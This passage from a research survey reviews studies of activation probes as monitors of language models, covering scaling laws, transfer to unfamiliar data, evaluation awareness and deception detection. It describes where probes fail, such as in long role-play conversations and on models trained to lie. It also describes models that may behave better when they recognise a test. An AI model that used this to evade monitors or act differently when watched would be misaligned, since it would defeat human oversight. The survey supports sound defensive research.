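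Minimal pairs reduce nuisance features but don't remove them all. The language model Claude wrote both the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, and it used some words mostly in one or the other. Wu and Wei edited many pairs to correct this. After the edits, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 7,377, out of about 523,000 pairs in total.

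### The two scaling laws

With enough labelled examples, a probe's error levels off at a floor that depends on the size of the model. Wu and Wei describe the floor with a power law,

E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of weights in billions, A is the floor for a 1B model and α determines how fast the floor falls as models grow. They fitted it to the errors after training on a million examples. For the all-layer probe on Truth, the error fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest, which gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling of size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86.

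A second law gives the error after training on D labelled examples:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

An untrained probe has an error of 0.5, which is chance. The fraction B / (B + D√N) is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that remains. It equals one half when D = B/√N, so B is the number of examples a 1B model needs to get halfway. Because D and N appear only as D√N, a model four times as large needs half as many examples to get equally far.

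For Qwen2.5 on Truth, B is about 3,400. The floor for a 7B model is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or 0.098. With 1,000 examples, D√N is 2,646 and the fraction is 3,400/(3,400 + 2,646), or 0.56, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56, or about 0.32. For a 72B model, the floor is 0.059, the fraction is 0.29 and the predicted error is about 0.18. The larger model therefore reduces the predicted error by about 0.14 with 1,000 examples, compared with about 0.04 with unlimited examples, when the error falls to the floor.

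The measured difference between the 7B and 72B models is even larger than the formula predicts. To reach an error of 0.20, the probe on the 7B model needed about 6,200 examples, compared with the formula's 3,800, and the probe on the 72B model needed 480, compared with 850. Probes on larger models didn't always need fewer examples. The probe on the 3B model needed 3,100, half as many as the one on the 7B model, and the probe on the 14B model needed fewer than the one on the 32B model. Across all 70 combinations of model size and number of examples, the formula was typically off by 0.03 and at most by 0.115.

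The square root also fits some families better than others. When Wu and Wei replaced √N with N^c and fitted c separately for each family, c ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. Larger models therefore need far fewer labels in some families, but size makes little difference in others.

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to a family's smaller models and predicting the error on the next larger one. With a million training examples, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, but across all training set sizes only 47% were. The laws still did better than assuming that the next model would have the same error as the largest one already tested. With a million examples, 72% of the laws' predictions were within 25% of the measured error, compared with 49% for that assumption.

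### How much the family matters

The table compares the families' errors at a common size, which Wu and Wei don't do. It gives the error floor of the all-layer probe on Truth for an 8B model in each family, calculated from their published constants. The last column is their estimate of how many labelled examples an 8B model needs to get halfway from chance to that floor.

| Family | Models tested | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | Floor at 8B | Examples to get halfway at 8B |
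|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.057 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.072 | 440 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.086 | 510 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.094 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.106 | 1,000 |

At the same size, a probe on OLMo-3 has almost twice the error of a probe on Qwen3.5. By the same calculation, a probe on a 9B Qwen3.5 model has an error floor of 0.055, about the error Wu and Wei measured on the 72B Qwen2.5 model. Changing to a newer family can therefore help as much as an eightfold increase in size. Wu and Wei don't compare probe errors with general benchmark scores, so we can't tell from their results whether benchmarks would have ranked the families in the same order.

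The floors are more reliable than the slopes. Ministral-3 has the flattest slope (α = 0.10), but it comes from only three models, with 3B to 14B weights. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to three neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, α ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, compared with 0.22 for all seven together. Ministral-3's models may therefore improve with size as quickly as Qwen2.5's. The slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than any from a comparable range of Qwen2.5 sizes, so their differences from Qwen2.5 are more likely to be real.

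The benefit of size also depends on what the probe has to detect. Doubling the size of a Gemma-4 model cuts the probe's error on Truth by 21% but its error on Policy violation by only about 3%. A developer who measured the improvement on one task and assumed it would be the same on another could badly overestimate how much a larger model would help.

Families differ in their training as well as their design, and training alone has a large effect. Wu and Wei used the last-token probe on Truth to test saved versions of OLMo-3 7B from different points in its pretraining. The error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. The second stage lowered the error by 30% while the model stayed the same size. Based on the slope that Wu and Wei fitted to OLMo-3 with this probe, a developer would need a model about 3.5 times as large to get the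 same improvement from size.

Training a model to follow instructions usually lowers the probes' error too, and nearly all deployed models have had such training. On OLMo-3 7B, it lowered the error from 0.111 to 0.096. With probes trained on 100,000 examples, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had 60% to 87% of the base models' error. The laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error on the instruction-tuned models in every case, by an average of 0.084 across all numbers of examples. A team planning a monitor should therefore fit the laws to the kind of model it will deploy.

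For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, it isn't clear whether to put the total or the active size into the formula. A Qwen3.5 model with 35B weights, of which 3B are active at a time, had an error of 0.044. This is between the 0.028 that the family's formula gives for the total size and the 0.089 it gives for the active size.

### When the all-layer probe is worth its extra weights

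The all-layer probe needs many labelled examples to outperform the last-token probe. On Truth, it first did so at 10,000 examples on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With 32 examples on the 72B model, its AUROC was 0.28 lower than the last-token probe's. With a million examples, its AUROC was 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model and less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. A better probe can thus make up for some of the weakness of a small model, but only if the developer has enough labels to train it.

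The laws can help with this choice. From the smaller Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei predicted that the two probes would do equally well on the 32B model at 9,300 examples, and the measured figure was 9,100. They repeated the exercise for 200 random combinations of model, dataset and number of examples. Choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for a fixed rule that switches probes at 10,000 examples. When it gave the worse probe, the extra error was small, averaging 0.006, because the laws are mostly wrong where the two probes perform similarly. The difference between the probes can be many times larger than that.

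Replacing the linear head with a small neural network that read the same layer and token changed the AUROC by an average of only −0.001 across 13 models. The choice of layer mattered much more. The best layer of each Qwen2.5 model was 64% to 80% of the way through the network, and reading it instead of the last layer lowered the error by 0.018 to 0.085. The large speech comparisons also found little difference between heads that received the same layers.

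### How unfamiliar the test data were

All of Wu and Wei's tests used data from the same source as the training data. Truth and Sycophancy come closest to an out-of-distribution test, because their test statements concern kinds of fact that don't occur in the training examples, such as who is married to whom. But some test answers are partly predictable from spelling. For statements about given names, a classifier that read only one statement at a time had an AUROC of 0.85, probably because many full names contain a variant of the given name.

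The other four datasets only keep the pairs separate between training and test data. A jailbreak probe is tested on new requests, but these use the same collection of 261 jailbreak texts and codes as the training requests. Wu and Wei could have trained a probe on plain requests and tested it on disguised ones, but they don't report such a test. The laws therefore predict how well a probe will do on more data of the same kind, but don't show that the error on a new kind of attack would fall with model size at the same rate, or at all.

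### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on less familiar data. Their probes detect high-stakes conversations, in which a language model's answer could contribute to serious harm, such as a request for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, while the six test sets included medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC above 0.91, which is good for probes trained only on invented conversations. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so some of this success may come from learning how GPT-4o uses the term "high-stakes".

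The probes also have a weakness at strict thresholds that the average AUROC doesn't reflect. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

They also trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B, and report that probes on models of different sizes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the 27B model belongs to a different family from the 8B and 70B models. Still, it suggests that a probe can work on unfamiliar conversations without a 70B backbone.

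The last-token probe, which did well with few examples in Wu and Wei's tests, consistently did badly here. The best probes combined information from every token. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging what is at stake often requires the whole conversation. Another possible reason is that a real medical note ends very differently from an invented chat, so the final token may be especially unfamiliar, though they didn't test this.

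Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kinds of data in the test sets clearly improved the probes. With more such examples, they outperformed Llama-3.3-70B itself when prompted to classify the conversation. Wu and Wei's label law counts every example equally, which makes sense when all the examples come from the same source. When the test data is unfamiliar, a few examples that resemble it can improve a probe more than many that don't.

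Single words still caused the probe to misclassify text. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and its classification changed when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". Minimal pairs are meant to discourage such mistakes, but the probe's training data didn't consist of them.

### Security flaws in code

*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested whether probes could recognise types of security flaw that were absent from their training data. Wiryadi trained a probe on each of five models, using Python functions with four types of flaw and their repaired versions. The out-of-distribution test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which programmers had fixed by changing a single function. It measured the win rate, which is how often the probe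 scored the flawed function higher than its repaired version (50% by chance).

| Model | AUROC on familiar types of flaw | Win rate on new types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.846 | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.844 | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.821 | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.787 | 63.4% |
| Devstral-Small | 0.771 | 66.9% |

The largest model, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, had the lowest win rate. The models' ranking on new types of flaw was also almost the reverse of their ranking on familiar types, with a rank correlation of −0.8 (calculated for this report from Wiryadi's figures). With only five models, this could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the win rates all overlap, and the test on familiar types used only 152 functions. The results don't show the steady improvement with size that Wu and Wei found, but they also don't establish that larger models make worse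 monitors.

A probe with a win rate of 61% to 67% is also far from a usable monitor. Comparing a function with its own repaired version keeps almost everything else constant, whereas a monitor in use would have to judge each function on its own against a fixed threshold. Wiryadi leaves this step to future work.

The probes outperformed the models' own judgement. Wiryadi asked each model whether a function was vulnerable and compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". This method had a lower win rate than the probe for every model and prompt. When the models could reason before answering, the probes' advantage was small and statistically significant only for the 33B model.

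### Why two studies of evaluation awareness disagree

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or in real use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than afterwards. Two studies used probes to measure how this ability changes with model size, and reached different conclusions.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness rises with model size as a power law, across models from 0.27B to 70B parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports no general rise. In its tests, the probe on a 1B Llama model had an AUROC of 0.860, while the probe on an 8B Llama model had only 0.718.

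Both studies used nearly the same method. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts that suggest a test, did the same for prompts that suggest real use, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference in each layer is a direction, which serves as the probe. They applied these probes to prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a separate collection labeled as testing or real use, and reported the result for the best layer.

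The choice of models explains much of the conflict. These are the AUROCs that Nayan and colleagues found for models trained to follow instructions, from the smallest to the largest in each family:

| Family | AUROC of the best layer |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 1B 0.680, 4B 0.755, 12B 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1 and 3.2 | 1B 0.860, 3B 0.696, 8B 0.718 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B 0.707, 1.5B 0.659, 7B 0.675 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.6B 0.718, 1.7B 0.750, 4B 0.748, 8B 0.727, 14B 0.684 |

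Only Gemma-3 shows a clear rise. The 2025 paper relies heavily on this family and leaves out Qwen, whose results don't follow the trend, according to the paper's appendix. It reports 15 models in total but names only ten outside the Qwen family, and five of those are Gemma-3 models. Its two Llama models have 8B and 70B weights, so it couldn't have shown an unusually good result from a 1B Llama model. Nayan and colleagues probed no model above 14B, so they can't rule out a rise at larger sizes.

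The two studies also score the probes differently. The 2025 paper scores a probe by how far its AUROC is from 0.5, so a reversed probe with an AUROC of 0.2 counts as much as a normal probe with 0.8. Nayan and colleagues report the highest AUROC, so a reversed probe does not improve the result. Reversed layers must be fairly common, because the 4B Gemma-3 model had an average AUROC of only 0.465 over all layers, even though its best layer had 0.755.

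Choosing the best layer using the test data inflates both sets of scores, probably more for larger models, which usually have more layers to choose from. The comparison between the 1B and 8B Llama models also depends on using the best layer. Averaged over all layers, their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.556 and 0.552.

As with the deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a low score doesn't mean the information is missing from the model. On Gemma-2 9B, the best probe of this kind had an AUROC of 0.707. When Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset itself, it reached 0.996 on held-out prompts from the same dataset. The small difference between 1B and 12B models in such tables may therefore reflect how well a direction carries over from one set of prompts to another.

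The near-perfect score may reflect prompt format, since test prompts and everyday prompts often differ in format. A probe can separate multiple-choice questions from casual requests without detecting anything about evaluation. Nayan and colleagues therefore tested probes on a dataset where test prompts and everyday prompts each appear in both formats. On this dataset, even Gemma-3's scores no longer rose with model size. The AUROCs for the 1B, 4B and 12B models were 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728.

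## Whether a language model represents a concept the same way in every context

A model represents a concept consistently if a direction learned in one context also separates the classes in another, such as a new topic, a new wording or a longer conversation. The evaluation-awareness probes' scores depended on the format of the prompts, which suggests that models often don't represent concepts consistently. If some models are more consistent than others, this could explain why probes that do equally well on familiar data perform differently on unfamiliar data. Researchers have tested consistency mostly with true and false statements, which are easy to write and label.

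### How correct labels can teach the wrong feature

Suppose a developer trains a truth probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Paris is in Australia" (false). The probe may learn to detect whether a statement is true, or only whether the city and the country belong together, because both features fit every training label. The two features differ for "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though Paris and France belong together.

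Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let a be +1 if the two places it names belong together and −1 if they don't. A linear probe computes w₁t + w₂a. In affirmative statements a equals t, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)t, and only the sum of the weights matters. In negated statements a equals −t, so the score is (w₁ − w₂)t. With w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.7, the probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one wrongly. Its AUROC is 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones, where chance would give 0.5.

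### Whether the probes or the models are at fault

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained to detect truth in LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, did poorly on negated statements. The probes were small neural networks trained on the model's activations for affirmative statements about six subjects. At the three late layers tested, they classified 81% to 83% of affirmative scientific statements correctly but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding the affirmative versions of the same statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%. The paper concludes that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

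Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the problem to the models instead. They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (which finds the widest gap between the classes), the difference between the class averages, and a small neural network. For each of six topics, including animals, cities and inventors, they trained the probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer.

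| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results on models from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes are good enough to find a truth direction where one exists.

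In a control with random weights, the four probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals when applied to an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. Random networks did much better in the experiments with cartoon scenes, but there the answer was in the pixels, whereas a statement about an animal doesn't contain the knowledge needed to judge it. The control shows that the probes detect something the model learned in pretraining. That could still be which words belong together, because an untrained network hasn't learned that either.

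The criterion for success is very lenient. If every result were a coin toss, a model would pass on four or more of the six topics 34% of the time, so the middle models' scores are weak evidence of consistency. Llama-2-7B failed on all six, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, so it probably ranks negated statements in reverse, as in the calculation with Paris.

The comparison also can't show which difference between the models matters. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B each pass on four more topics than Llama-2-7B, but the first is larger, while the second is newer and about the same size. Instruction tuning made a difference only at 70B, on one topic. The eight models are four base models and their tuned versions, all from Meta.

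### How the answer depends on the layer

The same model can pass the negation test at one layer and fail it at another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, while those at middle layers did well.

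The reason is that the model has two directions related to truth, which *Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had described. One separates true from false statements, whether they are affirmative or negated. The other reverses between affirmative and negated statements, like the feature a in the calculation. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

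Bao and colleagues read layer 12 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of the tuned version. The model may therefore have failed on two of the six topics because they read it just before the two directions separate, and it might have passed on all six at a later layer. The choice of layer is less likely to explain the LLaMA 30B result, because Levinstein and Herrmann read layers close to the output. That result fits the view that some older models are less consistent.

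The probe's training data also matter. Bürger and colleagues trained their detector on both affirmative and negated statements so that it could find the general direction. It detected 95% of the cases in a set of more realistic lying scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A probe can find a general direction only if the model has one, but training on affirmative statements alone does not favour that direction over others.

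### Instructions, harder questions and long conversations

Changes other than negation can also make a truth probe fail. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in early and middle layers. Making the statements harder had a similar effect. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 when tested on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so much of the information was present, but in a direction the first probe didn't use.

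Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that what a direction represents can reverse during a conversation. They trained a factuality probe for Gemma 3 27B on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. In some training examples, the model had been told to give opposite answers, so that the probe would learn which answers were true rather than which were expected. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant claims spiritual powers and finally describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the subject of the conversation as more factual than true ones.

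Answers to the general questions kept roughly their original scores, so a developer who tested the probe only on those questions after a long conversation would have found nothing wrong. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations change with the role it is playing. Probes may also be less reliable in long conversations without role-play. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie but poorly to longer ones.

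### Whether varied training data solve the problem

In 2024, Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to find one direction for truthfulness that works across many tasks (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*). A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that dataset and 54% accurate on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. After training on 41 datasets from other tasks, the probe was 69% accurate on the same eight. A probe that used the difference between class averages instead of logistic regression was 70% accurate.

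The number of examples mattered much less than the number of datasets. Ten examples from each dataset, or about 410 in all, worked nearly as well as 800 from each. The improvement supports the idea of a shared direction, but the monitor is still wrong on 30% of balanced examples, which is too often for it to be ready for use.

Probes for harmful requests show a similar gap. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, with ten prompts for each kind. The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on data like their training data. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers took the highest of the 55 scores for each prompt. Average accuracy on this test was 0.65, even though the safe prompts were school mathematics problems, which look nothing like harmful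 requests.

The 55 directions were nearly parallel in almost every layer. This doesn't prove that the model has one consistent direction for harm, because all the safe training prompts came from a single collection, Alpaca. Each probe may have learned partly to recognise Alpaca's style, which would explain both the shared direction and the drop on new data.

A formula from Ying and colleagues appears to predict how well a probe will transfer. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, trained on two kinds of truth, they calculate

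cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The ordinary cosine counts all directions equally, including thousands in which the activations hardly vary. This version gives such directions little weight. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The formula is less useful for planning than it appears from these figures. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B classifies that data almost perfectly, agreeing with B is nearly the same as being right, so the formula should fit closely. A developer also needs labelled examples of the new kind to train probe B, and could use them to measure probe A's AUROC directly.

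### Reusing a probe on a model's successor

The results are better for consistency between a model and its successors. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model was made by distillation, which means fine-tuning the base model on text written by a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated in each successor. The AUROCs are for XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Each test used types of prompt that were not in the training data.

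| Base model | AUROC on base model | Distilled model: rotation | Distilled model: AUROC | Chat model: rotation | Chat model: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 33.6° | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 24.2° | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 17.4° | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 17.1° | 0.938 |

The size of the rotation doesn't predict the change in AUROC. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

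A probe can remain accurate after a rotation. Suppose the probe uses only the first of two coordinates, the unsafe and safe prompts have means of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92. If the means rotate by 30° in the successor without changing length, their first coordinates shrink to ±cos 30°, or ±0.87, and the AUROC falls only to 0.89.

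The successor might instead leave the first coordinate unchanged and move the means to (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6). This rotates the direction between the classes by 31°, but the old probe's scores stay the same because it doesn't use the second coordinate. A new probe could separate the classes better by using both coordinates, and the old probe would achieve 86% (cos 31°) of the new one's separation. If the noise in the second coordinate is three times as large, that coordinate is almost useless even to the new probe, and the old probe achieves 98% of the new one's separation.

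On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, although the cosines of the angles were only 0.82 to 0.86. This fits the idea that part of the rotation is in directions the probe doesn't read, but Tsatsos treats the result as exploratory because it comes from four families.

Later training can make a model represent a concept less consistently across contexts. Ying and colleagues trained truth probes separately on base and chat models and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, for the chat versions. A developer can't assume that every probe will keep working after chat training just because one for harmful requests did.

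A probe trained on one model's activations is useless on an unrelated model, whose activations have different coordinates and often a different number of them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) instead describes each input by its angles to several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. Every model processes the same anchors, so a probe trained on the angles in one model can run on another without new labels. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC margin over chance. When the task was to predict the correct answer to a two-choice question, AUROC hardly changed on MMLU, a set of exam questions (0.962 to 0.959), but fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, keeping 58% of the margin over chance.

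*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) compared ways of mapping one model's activations onto another's using unlabelled text, and found that better alignment did not necessarily mean better probe transfer.

### Why the threshold doesn't carry over

A threshold set on one dataset can fail on another even when the AUROC stays stable. The thresholds that Tsatsos set on XSTest missed most of the toxic prompts in another test set, OR-Bench, which also contains harmless prompts that sound harmful.

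At the default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes therefore respond partly to alarming language. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on OR-Bench was 0.669, barely higher than the 0.640 of a text-only classifier.

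The same probes raised more false alarms on the distilled successor models, flagging 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, although the AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. A developer who reuses a probe after distillation should therefore set a new threshold even if the AUROC is unchanged.

### Linear readability before fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune a backbone need to know whether the result will generalise, and a probe on the original model may help predict this. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started from facts a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, fine-tuned the model on some of the place-animal pairs, such as Paris and "crab", and tested it on other places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should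 also answer "crab" for Munich, but only if it uses what it had already learned about continents.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's representation of each place. Across 70 kinds of fact, the correlation between probe accuracy and success on the new places was 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models. How well the model could state the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. After they controlled for this ability, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the places or other subjects appear in pretraining text, the correlation with probe accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82.

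Even when a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal, the continent that animal stood for was among the probe's top three choices more often than expected by chance. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on the same structure that a linear probe uses.

For a monitor, the result suggests training a probe on the frozen model first and being wary of fine-tuning if the probe does badly. But Mehri and Schütze compared kinds of fact within each model rather than comparing models, so they didn't test whether readability identifies the better backbone. Their test places also came from the same set as the training places, and the experiment included nothing like a nuisance feature that changes in use.

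### What it costs to measure consistency in advance

Before deployment, a developer can measure how consistently a model represents a concept in any context that can be written down. Some contexts require almost no new labelling. Negating a statement reverses its label, and adding an instruction or placing the same question after a long conversation normally leaves the label unchanged, so one labelled set can be used for many tests.

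New topics and new kinds of harm require new labels, but a rough check needs only a few. If a probe performs at chance, the standard error of its measured AUROC is √((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With ten of each, the 95% margin is about 0.26, small enough to detect a complete reversal. With 50 of each, it is 0.11, small enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.65 from chance. Detecting small losses takes far more data. Even with XSTest's 450 prompts, the 95% interval for the distilled Llama model included a loss of 0.034.

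Setting a threshold requires more examples. Measuring the false alarm rate requires only harmless examples, but it takes about 1,000 of them to measure a rate of 1% to within 0.6 percentage points. Measuring the share of harmful requests caught requires labelled harmful requests from the new context. For training, the results from Liu and colleagues suggest using a fixed labelling budget to label a few examples from each of many sources. The scaling laws for probes don't cover how to divide the budget among sources.

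Deception is the hardest concept to label, because a label requires knowing what the model believes as well as what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models trained to lie for tests of deception detectors could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. They built test models whose beliefs they could check. When they prompted 31 ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, both activation probes were much less accurate. A developer who had measured consistency only with prompted lies would have expected the probes to work on those models too.
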